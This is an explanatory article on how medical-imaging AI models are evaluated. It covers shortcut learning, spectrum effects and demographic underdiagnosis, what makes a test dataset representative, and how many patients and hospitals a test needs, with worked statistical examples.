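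Clustering can also miss subtle differences in how machines produce images, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (October 2026). Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, so these differences may not be visible in the network's internal representation even though they cause errors. Hospital records often don't show them either, because nobody logs them. *Beyond Metadata* (July 2026) makes the related point that the groups on which a model fails don't always match the categories in the data developers have.

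### Obvious disease and healthy comparisons

Some test sets mislead because their patients are too easy to classify. Disease ranges from barely visible to unmistakable, and patients without the disease range from healthy to ill with something that looks similar. A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on this mix, and epidemiologists call this dependence a spectrum effect.

Suppose a model has these rates of correct answers:

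| Type of patient | Correct answers | Share of the test set's ill or non-ill patients | Share at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, advanced disease | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| Ill, early disease | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Not ill, otherwise well | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Not ill, similar-looking condition | 80% | 0% | 50% |

The model's sensitivity falls from 94% on the test set to 75% at the clinic, and its specificity falls from 99% to just under 90%, even though the model has not changed and uses no shortcut. Correcting the predictive values for the clinic's prevalence doesn't account for these drops, because the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

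Medical archives tend to contain clear cases. Roberts and colleagues point out that researchers are more likely to publish interesting, unusual or severe cases of COVID-19, and the public collections drew on those papers. They add that the most useful algorithms would detect disease early, which is where such a collection helps least. Severity can also introduce a shortcut. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken from the front instead of from behind, so a network may associate the direction of the X-ray with severe disease.

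Spectrum effects can hide or exaggerate a problem at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on all of a hospital's images, with imprecise labels, might well score higher on an outside dataset for which a doctor had picked out clear examples. The same kind of selection could explain the largest gain in Yu's review, on breast ultrasound images. In the hip fracture study, leaving the subtle fractures out of the test set would have raised the sensitivity, because the network found all 192 of the moderately displaced fractures.

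In a 2019 international competition on diagnosing skin lesions, the best algorithm scored 82.0% on images like those in the familiar benchmark but 58.8% on a dataset designed to be closer to the variety of real practice, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review. Both figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the scores for each diagnosis. Some of the drop came from diagnoses missing from the training data rather than from harder cases.

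*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found a similar gradient, with the highest AUCs in specialist clinics and the lowest with smartphone images. The camera and the patients both change with the setting, so the gradient does not show how much each contributes. Having doctors read the same images, as Wu and colleagues did, would help separate the two effects.

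### Missing groups of patients

A dataset may contain few or no patients of a certain age, ethnic background or skin colour, in which case a good overall score is weak evidence that a model works for them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, separately and combined (707,626 images in total). They measured underdiagnosis as the share of patients with some disease whom the network labelled "no finding", meaning no visible disease.

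In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Having few images might explain part of this for patients under 20, who made up only 2.2% of the Boston images, and Hispanic patients, who made up 6.4%, but it can't explain the result for women, who made up 48%. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 were underdiagnosed more often, although the researchers had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

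Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, offered another explanation, which is that healthy X-rays are more common in some groups than others. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A network that can detect a patient's approximate age can learn to use it, much as the pneumonia networks used the hospital, and give all younger patients a higher "no finding" score. If one threshold applies to everybody, the network will then classify more of the ill younger patients as healthy and falsely diagnose fewer of the healthy ones.

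Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis moved in opposite directions across groups, and they took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than random error. But differences in disease prevalence between groups would produce the same pattern. Developers could correct for those differences by setting a separate threshold for each group or reweighting the training data, although Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that separate thresholds become unworkable when groups overlap or are small.

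The reply raised the harder problem that if doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, both the training and the test labels would contain the same mistakes. A network that copied the doctors' bias would then look fair, and one that spotted the missed disease would look biased. The software that extracted the labels from written reports also agreed only moderately with radiologists about "no finding" (0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). The 2021 study therefore shows that the networks' errors differ between groups but not why.

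*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a large pretrained model from 2022, on five X-ray collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their written reports without any diagnosis labels. On 666 Stanford images labelled by radiologists, which avoids the worst of the label problem, it detected three findings about as well as three radiologists or better, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But the gaps between demographic groups in how often it missed disease were larger than the radiologists' average gaps.

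The result by race is weaker than the paper suggests. Black patients supplied about 5% of the whole Stanford collection, which would be about 36 of the 666 images, and only those with the disease in question count towards missed diagnoses. The paper reports P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far too small for so few patients. They probably come from treating 1,000 random redraws of the same images as new data. The evidence on age is stronger because it uses far more images. In the full Boston collection, the rate of false "no finding" labels differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. In the Spanish collection, for 45 of 48 findings, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients.

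Yang and colleagues also showed that age, sex and race could be predicted from the model's internal representation of an X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for recognising Black patients, while radiologists did little better than guessing on race. As with the hospitals, this does not show that the model uses the information to diagnose.

Dermatology has a more straightforward shortage of data. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, assembled a public set of skin images with a wide range of skin tones and diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. The AUCs of leading models were 29% to 40% lower on this set than in the models' original tests. Besides its range of skin tones, the set differed in including many uncommon diseases and only lesions that a doctor had thought worth removing or sampling. Its harmless lesions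 are therefore likely to be ones that resemble cancer, so part of the drop is probably a spectrum effect.

Later work suggests a smaller but persistent gap. The December 2025 meta-analysis found an average AUC difference of 0.07 between lighter and darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a large pretrained model, though only one dermatologist graded the answers. SkinGPT-4 and CheXzero both predate 2025, and less is known about how the newest models perform on these groups.

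The archives used to train most skin models still contain too few images of dark skin, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a July 2026 review. The gap is also difficult to measure because most studies sort patients by the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, an October 2026 review, notes that the scale's designers did not intend it as a general measure of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether its ratings are repeatable.

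### Can better training remove the problem?

One objection is that these are training faults, and that developers who train their models properly can manage with narrower test data. Some evidence supports the first claim. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the gap between the internal and Indiana scores disappeared. In Daneshjou's experiment, fine-tuning on diverse skin images narrowed the performance gap.

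Both remedies required knowing which feature was causing trouble and having patients who broke the pattern. Methods for "group-robust" training have the same requirements. The best-known, GroupDRO, adjusts the network to reduce its error on whichever group it does worst on, so it needs a group label for each image. Later methods need fewer group labels, for example by giving extra weight to images that a first model got wrong. *Beyond Metadata* describes missing labels as a gap because such methods assume the labels exist. Daneshjou and colleagues found that leading robust training methods could not correct their models' biases without diverse training data.

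If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, some methods cannot work even in principle. One popular method trains a network to ignore which source an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues explain that, with such a dataset, the network would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

Adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) warn in *In the Picture* that merging datasets from different sources can create new shortcuts, as it did in the COVID-19 studies. Developers often begin with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *In the Picture* cites recent results in which this made networks more sensitive to shortcuts than pretraining on a million radiology images did.

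Even if training could remove most shortcuts, testers would still have to check that it had, and an external test can miss some of them. It can reveal that a model relies on one hospital's style of marker, because other hospitals use different ones, but doctors everywhere put drains into patients with a pneumothorax. Suppose that a model only detects drains, and that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have one, compared with 5% of other patients. By the formula for a yes-or-no feature, its AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.875, almost the same as the real network's 0.87. The real network did more than detect drains, since it scored above chance on patients without them. But the drain detector would get about 0.875 at every hospital with similar habits, so testing at twenty more would not reveal the problem. On untreated patients arriving at an emergency department, its AUC would be close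 to 0.5.

DeGrave and colleagues also found signs that COVID-19 detectors can use shortcuts that still work at new hospitals. Networks could tell a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or from behind, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it as a shortcut in both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that some of the performance that remained on external images might also be due to shortcuts. Zech and colleagues gave portable X-ray machines as another example, because hospitals use them for patients too ill to be moved, who are more likely to have pneumonia.

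To expose this kind of shortcut, testers need images in which the clue and the disease do not occur together. For pneumothorax, these are X-rays taken before the drain goes in. For COVID-19, Roberts and colleagues recommend X-rays taken before the pandemic, where any positive result must be false.

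## What does it mean for a dataset to be representative?

A dataset can be called representative only in relation to a target population, meaning the patients, settings and equipment for which developers intend the system. They therefore need to define that population first. For example, chest X-rays of pneumothorax taken before a drain is inserted are a good match for untreated patients arriving at an emergency department, but not for a hospital's archive, where most patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain.

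A useful definition of the target population is narrow. Sourlos and colleagues give the example of telling normal from abnormal chest X-rays in patients who come to the emergency department of a referral hospital. The target population may differ from the source population, the group from which researchers recruit. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a July 2026 primer, describes a drug meant only for premenopausal women. Participants in a study of that drug need not resemble the general population, and including everybody could make the estimate less precise.

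### Which features have to match

Several features of the patients and their images can change a model's measured accuracy:

| Feature | Why a mismatch matters |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity | Groups differ in how common a disease is and sometimes in how it looks |
| Disease severity and type | Advanced disease is usually easier to see than early disease |
| Clinical setting | Screening programmes, emergency departments and referral hospitals see different illnesses at different rates |
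| Scanner and protocol | Manufacturer, slice thickness and radiation dose change the image |
| Period | New machines, treatments and diseases change both the patients and the images |

Demographic features are the easiest to compare, because censuses count them, but they are not enough. A lung screening programme and a hospital's chest clinic could have patients of the same ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds, but Sourlos and colleagues consider screening scans unsuitable for testing software meant for routine hospital CT, because the protocols and the prevalence differ. They also point out that MIMIC-CXR, a Boston chest X-ray collection that researchers often use as an external test, comes mainly from one hospital's emergency department.

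A dataset can also be unrepresentative when it matches the target population on each feature separately. Suppose half of the target population are women and half are over 65. A dataset could have those proportions and consist entirely of women aged 65 or younger and men over 65.

Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, quote a warning from the *Dictionary of Epidemiology* that a sample resembling the population on the factors researchers checked may still differ on others. They argue that a sample needs to match the population only in the features that influence the result, provided that the same causes are at work in both groups.

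They developed this argument for treatment effects, but it also applies to diagnostic accuracy. If a model does worse on older patients only because more of them have their X-rays taken lying down, a test set with the right share of lying-down X-rays will give the right accuracy whatever its patients' ages. In practice nobody has a complete list of influences on accuracy, so age stays on the list partly as a stand-in for those that nobody recorded.

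### Matching proportions or covering groups

People who call a dataset representative may mean either of two things, which *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) calls reflection and coverage. A dataset reflects the population if each group makes up the same share of the dataset as of the population. It covers the population if it contains enough patients from every relevant group, whatever their shares. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes the same ambiguity in how machine-learning researchers use the word.

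The two aims conflict when data are limited and an important group is small. Suppose a cancer has a common type and a rare type, and the rare type makes up 5% of cases. A model finds 95% of the common cancers and 75% of the rare ones, so its true overall sensitivity is 94%. Testers don't know this, and they can afford to collect 200 cancers. They could match the population's proportions or collect equal numbers of each type:

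| | Matching set | Covering set |
|---|---|---|
| Common cancers | 190 | 100 |
| Rare cancers | 10 | 100 |
| Typical chance error in overall sensitivity | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Typical chance error in sensitivity for the rare type | 13.7 points | 4.3 points |

The errors are standard errors in percentage points. The 2.1 assumes that the testers know the true proportions and correct for them. The matching set estimates the average slightly better, which fits Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's point that reflection minimises average error. But it is a poor way to find out that the model misses a quarter of the rare cancers, because it contains only ten of them. About one time in four, the model would find at least nine of the ten and appear to do almost as well on them as on the common type.

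Half of the cancers in the covering set are of the difficult type, so without a correction the overall sensitivity measured on it is about 85%, nine points too low. With 10,000 cancers, the choice between a covering set and a matching set would hardly matter, since a matching set would contain 500 rare cancers. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that people stop calling data representative without explanation, and always state the target population, the sampling method and the known limits.

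A team that can recruit only five hospitals cannot realistically draw them at random from a whole country, because many would refuse. Agricultural researchers had the same problem with farm sites in the 1930s. Yates and Cochran wrote in 1938 that choosing sites entirely at random was usually impossible, and that deliberately including extreme ones could be worthwhile (quoted in Senn, 2022). By this reasoning, non-random choice does harm only to the extent that it leaves out certain types of site, so a rural clinic with an old scanner would be a more useful fifth site than another university hospital.

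### The dispute in epidemiology

Some epidemiologists reject representativeness as a goal. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, accept that opinion polls and some public-health work need representative samples but argue that scientific studies do not. Immunologists who experiment on hamsters, for example, choose very unusual ones rather than a typical sample. They want to learn how a mechanism works, and for that, carefully controlling other influences matters more than resembling any population.

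Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, agrees that studies of causes don't need to be representative. Doctors apply the results of good drug trials to patients in other countries many years later, without requiring those patients to resemble the participants in general. But he calls representativeness critical for studies that measure how frequent something is. Schooling and Jones (2014), in *Is representativeness the right question?*, also defend representative studies for measuring the burden of disease and for building risk models. They add that representativeness is specific to a time and place, so such studies need regular updates. One European model for predicting deaths from heart disease has separate versions for high-risk and low-risk countries, and a country can move from one category to the other.

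Sensitivity is also a frequency. A claim that a model has 91% sensitivity at a particular clinic describes a population, so Elwood's exception applies. Whether a network relies on chest drains is a question about how the network works, and the best evidence comes from a deliberately unbalanced set of images. Rothman's argument therefore supports building special test sets to find faults, but those sets cannot show what accuracy a clinic should expect.

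In a later paper, *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014), Rothman and colleagues argue that researchers who want to know how an effect varies between subgroups should design the study around those subgroups. This argument supports the covering set above.

Sikorski and colleagues think Rothman's original paper conflated two purposes, estimating an effect in a given population and understanding how the effect changes with other factors. A matching sample suits the first purpose and a balanced one the second. They say the balanced sample is always preferable if researchers know how the other factors are distributed in the target population, because they can then calculate the population figure from it. "Always" is a little strong, because the covering set in the example had a slightly larger error in the overall figure. They concede that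 researchers usually lack this knowledge of the target population.

*Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, a March 2026 paper, argues that random sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a study's findings to apply to a target population. It proposes asking instead about transportability, meaning whether a result from one population will hold in another. Researchers would then focus on identifying and recording the differences that matter between populations, rather than on collecting a perfect sample.

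### How patients enter the dataset

The way in which testers choose patients determines which measures a dataset can support. The main designs are these:

| Design | Who enters | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | Every eligible patient at a site during a set period | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and prevalence, for that site and period |
| Random | Patients drawn by chance from a list of all eligible ones | The same measures, for everybody on the list |
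| Enriched | Extra diseased or unusual patients, added on purpose | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC if the added patients are typical of their group; predictive values after a correction; not prevalence |
| Convenience | Whoever's images are available | None of these for a wider population without strong assumptions; useful for finding failures |

At 1% prevalence, a consecutive or random sample needs about 10,000 patients to include 100 with the disease. An enriched sample can give the same predictive value with far fewer patients if the testers record how they chose the patients.

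Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The testers build a test set from all 100 ill patients and a random one in nine of the 9,900 healthy ones, or 1,100. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 90 of the ill patients and 110 of the healthy ones, so 45% of its flags are correct. But each healthy patient in the test set represents nine at the clinic, so the 110 false alarms should count as 990. Then 90 of 1,080 flags are correct, or 8.3%, the same as if the testers had used all 10,000 patients.

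Sourlos and colleagues advise keeping the natural prevalence in datasets that test how software will perform in practice, and using balanced data for training. Natural prevalence is a safe choice, but the calculation shows that it isn't necessary. It matters more that the healthy patients are chosen at random. If the testers had picked 1,100 patients with unremarkable scans, a spectrum effect would have made the measured specificity too high.

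A disease can be so rare that no sampling design yields enough cases. Sourlos and colleagues mention a proposal to fill such gaps with computer-generated images, and note that the biases this might introduce are still under study. The proposal is weak for test sets because good results on generated images show only that the model can handle the disease as the generator depicts it.

### Measuring the match

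A single number can summarise how far a dataset's proportions are from the population's. One such number is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let $S$ be the dataset's shares, $T$ the population's shares, and $M$ the average of the two:

$$M(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[S(x) + T(x)]$$

$$D(S \parallel M) = \sum_x S(x) \log_2 \frac{S(x)}{M(x)}$$

$$\text{JSD} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(S \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(T \parallel M)}$$

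$D$ measures how surprising the first set of shares would be to somebody who expected the second. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no group in common. For a collection split 70/20/10 between three groups and a population split 50/30/20, the working is:

| Group | $S$ | $T$ | $M$ | $S \log_2(S/M)$ | $T \log_2(T/M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.1557 | −0.1315 |
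| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.0644 | 0.0789 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.0585 | 0.0830 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0304 |

The average of the two sums is 0.0316, and its square root is about 0.18.

Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, applied this measure to the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US repository set up to help researchers develop AI for COVID-19. By April 2023 its open collection held images from more than 55,000 patients at nine sites. The repository withholds about a fifth of its patients for independent testing (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023, *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*). Each time a new batch of data arrived, Whitney and colleagues compared all patients in the open collection to the 2020 US census, and those who had COVID-19 to case counts from the Centers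 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The match on age stayed about the same over time. The full collection matched the census on sex more closely than its COVID-19 patients matched the CDC's cases. From August 2022, the two comparisons were about equally close on race. The collection had a much higher share of Black patients than either the census or the case counts. This difference increases the measured distance, but it helps anyone measuring a model's accuracy among Black patients.

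Missing data made the results on race and ethnicity hard to interpret. Race was missing from more than 30% of the CDC's counts and about 10% of MIDRC's records, and ethnicity was missing from more than 40% of the CDC's counts. On ethnicity, MIDRC's COVID-19 patients matched the CDC's cases much less closely than MIDRC's full collection matched the census, which Whitney and colleagues attributed to the missing data.

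Suppose that a group makes up 20% of each of two populations, and that 10% of the records in one and 40% in the other lack an answer. If the calculation treats "not reported" as its own category, the distance is 0.30 even though the two populations have the same makeup. That is larger than the 0.18 for the real mismatch above. Leaving out the blank records would fix this only if the people with blank records were like everyone else.

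Whitney and colleagues summed only over categories in which both groups had patients, which could also mislead people who copy their method. Taken literally, this rule ignores any category that a dataset lacks altogether. Against the same 50/30/20 population, a collection split 70/30/0 should score 0.33, but under this rule it scores 0.11, which is better than the 70/20/10 collection that includes the third category. The rule probably made little difference to MIDRC's own figures, since a collection that large is unlikely to have had many empty categories.

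Neither comparison group was quite the right target population. A tool that reads chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 will be used on people whom a doctor has sent for an X-ray, and they are probably older and sicker than the public or the average person with a positive test. The study also left out things that might affect the images, such as the type of hospital and whether patients lived in cities. In a preprint version, Whitney and colleagues add that the CDC's counts include probable cases and some duplicates, and that MIDRC removes the real dates of scans to protect privacy, so nobody can compare one month's patients with that month's cases.

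### From one number to a matched sample

The distance for a whole category can be small even when a group is missing. If a group makes up 1% of the population and a dataset has none of its members, the distance can be as low as 0.07. For individual groups, Whitney and colleagues also suggest the participant-to-prevalence ratio, which some researchers use in clinical trials. It is a group's share of the participants divided by its share of the people with the disease. If the 50/30/20 split describes patients with the disease, the ratios for the 70/20/10 collection are 1.4, 0.67 and 0.5. The missing 1% group would have a ratio of 0.

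People commonly treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as adequate, but the preprint calls this range "somewhat ad hoc". Nobody has shown that a model's score on a group with a ratio of 0.8 is more trustworthy than its score on a group with a ratio of 0.7. The ratio measures only reflection, so in a dataset of 500 patients, a group that makes up 1% of the population can have a perfect ratio of 1 with just five patients.

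Testers with a large repository can choose a sample that matches their target. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Based Sampling of Patient Data for Rigorous Machine Learning/AI Performance Assessment*, describe a program for doing this with MIDRC. The user chooses a starting group of patients, the proportions wanted in the final sample, and the largest deviation allowed in any category. In a demonstration, they started with more than 4,000 patients and aimed for approximately the demographic mix in the CDC's data. With a 5% limit on deviations, the program returned 542 patients, and the average deviation was 1.0%. With a 10% limit, it returned 870 patients, and the average deviation was 2.1%.

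Most of the patients go unused because the scarcest group limits the sample. Suppose 4,000 patients split 70/20/10 across three groups, and the target is 50/30/20. The third group has 400 patients, who must make up 20% of the sample, so the sample can't exceed 2,000. If each share may be off by five percentage points, the 400 need only make up 15%, and the sample can grow to 2,667. Matching on several features at once leaves more patients unused, because the scarcest combination of features sets the limit. In the demonstration, the program discarded more than three quarters of the patients even at the looser setting.

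### Correcting the mix afterwards

Reweighting is an alternative that keeps every patient. Testers measure accuracy in each subgroup separately and then average the results, using the target population's proportions as weights:

$$\text{sensitivity in the target population} = \sum_g w_g \times \text{sensitivity in subgroup } g$$

Here $w_g$ is the subgroup's share of the ill patients in the target population. For the model that finds 95% of one type of cancer and 75% of another, expected sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% at a hospital where 80% of the cancers are of the first type. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, it is 85%. Each hospital can calculate this by counting its own cases of each type, without testing the model again. If a hospital doesn't know its mix, the model's expected sensitivity there is still between 75% and 95%, provided that the two types cover all of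 its cancers.

A model's overall sensitivity is the average of its subgroup sensitivities, weighted by each subgroup's share of the patients with the disease. These shares differ from the subgroups' shares of all clinic patients if the disease is more common in some subgroups than others. Suppose the model has 75% sensitivity in a group that makes up 20% of a clinic's patients but is twice as likely as the others to have the disease, and 95% sensitivity in everyone else. The first group supplies a third of the patients with the disease, so the overall sensitivity is 88%. Weighting by shares of all patients would give 91%. For specificity, the weights are shares of the patients without the disease.

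AUC needs a different method, because a weighted average of the subgroups' AUCs leaves out comparisons between patients from different subgroups. Testers can instead assign each patient a weight and multiply the two patients' weights to get the weight of each pair.

Reweighting assumes that the model performs equally well on a subgroup in the dataset and in the target population, which may be false if the scanners differ. It cannot help with a subgroup that has no patients in the dataset, and it is unreliable for one with very few. It also works only if someone recorded the subgroups. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* makes this point about estimating how common diabetes is. Researchers could weight each subgroup correctly if they knew them all, but the relevant subgroups are often unobserved, and then the estimate depends on unknown weights. Similarly,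 before the radiologist relabelled the pneumothorax images, nobody could have reweighted them by whether the patient had a drain.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the proportions of the target population are unknown. A hospital can often solve this problem by counting its own patients by age, severity and scanner. This is harder for a manufacturer that plans to sell to hospitals it has never seen, but it can publish results for each subgroup so that buyers can weight them to match their own patients.

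### What STANDING Together asks for

The most detailed guidance on describing health datasets comes from STANDING Together, an international project that ran from December 2021 to November 2023. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build datasets and 11 for people who use them.

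They ask builders to explain in plain language where the data came from, why the dataset exists, what it should not be used for, how they chose the patients, and what has changed over time. Builders should list the groups in the dataset and any known to be missing, and give the share of patients whose details are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". They should also describe possible biases in measurement and labelling. The paper's example of biased measurement is the pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor that overestimates blood oxygen in people with darker skin. The remaining items concern privacy, permissions, public involvement and any formal assessment of bias.

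Users of a dataset should decide in advance which groups a system might harm, and explain why the dataset suits the system's intended population. They should then report the system's accuracy for each group, with a measure of uncertainty, and look for other groups on which it does badly. If they adjusted the system to change its accuracy across groups, for example by setting separate thresholds, they should say how. They should also report the dataset's limits and any mismatch between its original purpose and the new one, and plan how to manage the remaining risks.

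The project reached people in 58 countries, and 194 people from 25 countries took part in the first of three online votes. The votes would remove an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and they removed none. A meeting of 26 people then used a stricter rule, keeping an item only if at least 70% were in favour, and removed three items. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought.

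A narrow dataset can follow all of the recommendations for builders, which call for disclosure but set no minimum number of patients per group and no limit on how far the dataset may differ from the population. Alderman and colleagues say that openly describing a dataset's gaps should count in its favour. Regulators and others consulted during the project said they found it hard to know what standard to set for acceptable practice, and the recommendations leave that decision to them.

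## How many patients and hospitals are enough?

The STANDING Together recommendations set no minimum number of patients, but testers can calculate one once they decide how precise a result they need. The number of patients with the disease limits how precisely testers can measure sensitivity, while how well the result predicts sensitivity at other hospitals is limited by the number of hospitals in the test.

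### From a margin of error to a number of patients

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is $p$, and testers run it on $n$ patients with the disease. The share it flags will differ from $p$ by chance. If the patients are independent of each other, the typical chance error (the standard error) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In about 95% of test sets, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Testers who want a margin of error $d$ therefore need $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n} = d$, which rearranges to

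$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ counts only patients with the disease, $p$ is the sensitivity the testers expect, and $d$ is the margin on each side. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, they need 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. Since $p$ is a guess, the number needed may differ. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the same margin requires 246 patients. The same formula works for specificity, with $n$ counting patients without the disease.

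The formula is approximate, particularly when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives a sample size of 158 patients rather than 139, probably because it uses a stricter type of interval.

Testers who enrol every patient in turn must divide $n$ by the prevalence to find how many patients they need. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) credits this step to the statistician Buderer. In breast screening, with about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 139 cancers requires about 23,000 consecutive examinations. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of those women would contribute about 14 cancers, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Finding 139 cancers in that subgroup would take about 230,000 examinations.

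Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program on almost exactly that number of mammograms, 22,673 from a Swiss screening programme. They included 130 cancers, and the program's sensitivity was 83.8%, with a 95% interval of 76.4% to 89.7%. The results for the three makes of machine were much less precise:

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
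|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 81.5–96.1% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 47.8–80.9% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 69.6–98.8% |

The program's scores, which run from 0 to 100 for each mammogram, were better evidence of a problem with the Philips machine than the 35 cancers, which would be weak evidence on their own. The median score was 3 on 5,764 Philips images, compared with 10 on the Siemens images and 8 on the GE images. A shift like this shows up in images of healthy women, so testers can look for it without collecting more cancer cases. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised sensitivity there to 77.1%, but the researchers chose the threshold on the same images, which inflates the figure.

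### What enrichment saves and what it costs

Most of those 23,000 examinations only help measure specificity, which can be estimated with far fewer. A test set of 139 women with cancer and about 3,460 randomly chosen healthy women would be enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point. That is about 3,600 women, less than a sixth of the consecutive sample.

How much enrichment distorts the results depends on where the extra cancers come from. An archive of cancers found at screening leaves out those that the radiologists missed. In the Swiss study, 15 of the 130 cancers were found in the year after a mammogram that the radiologists had read as normal. At its general threshold, the program flagged 99 of the 115 screening-detected cancers (86%) but 10 of the other 15 (67%). An enriched set with only screening-detected cancers would have put its sensitivity at 86% instead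 of 84%. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* recommends following studies on enriched sets with ones that enrol patients as they arrive.

Enrichment can also leave too few patients without the disease. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) tested a model that predicts whether a tumour would light up on MRI after an injection of contrast dye. Tumours lit up in 992 of the 1,109 test patients, which left only 117 for measuring specificity. Recalculating the positive predictive value for a prevalence of 10% gives 0.284, but that figure depends heavily on the specificity, which was 74.4% with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

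### Why 1,000 patients from one hospital tell less than 1,000 from twenty

The formula assumes that patients are independent, but patients at one hospital share its scanners, protocols and staff. If the model misreads one patient's scan because of the scanner, it will probably misread others too. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, the share of the variation between patients' results that comes from differences between hospitals. It is 0 if the hospital makes no difference and 1 if everybody at a hospital gets the same result.

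With $m$ patients from each hospital, testers need more patients than the simple formula suggests, by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 50 patients per hospital and $\rho$ = 0.05, it is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent patients who would be equally informative. For 1,000 patients and the same $\rho$:

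| Hospitals | Patients per hospital | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 10.95 | 91 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 |

When estimating the average across hospitals, one hospital contributes an effective sample size of at most $1/\rho$, which is 20 here, however many patients it supplies. A thousand patients with the disease from one hospital are still enough to estimate sensitivity at that hospital to within about 2 points. For sensitivity, $m$ counts only patients with the disease, so the penalty is smaller for rare diseases. With seven cancers per hospital, the design effect is 1.3, and the number of cancers needed rises from 139 to 181, which takes 26 hospitals.

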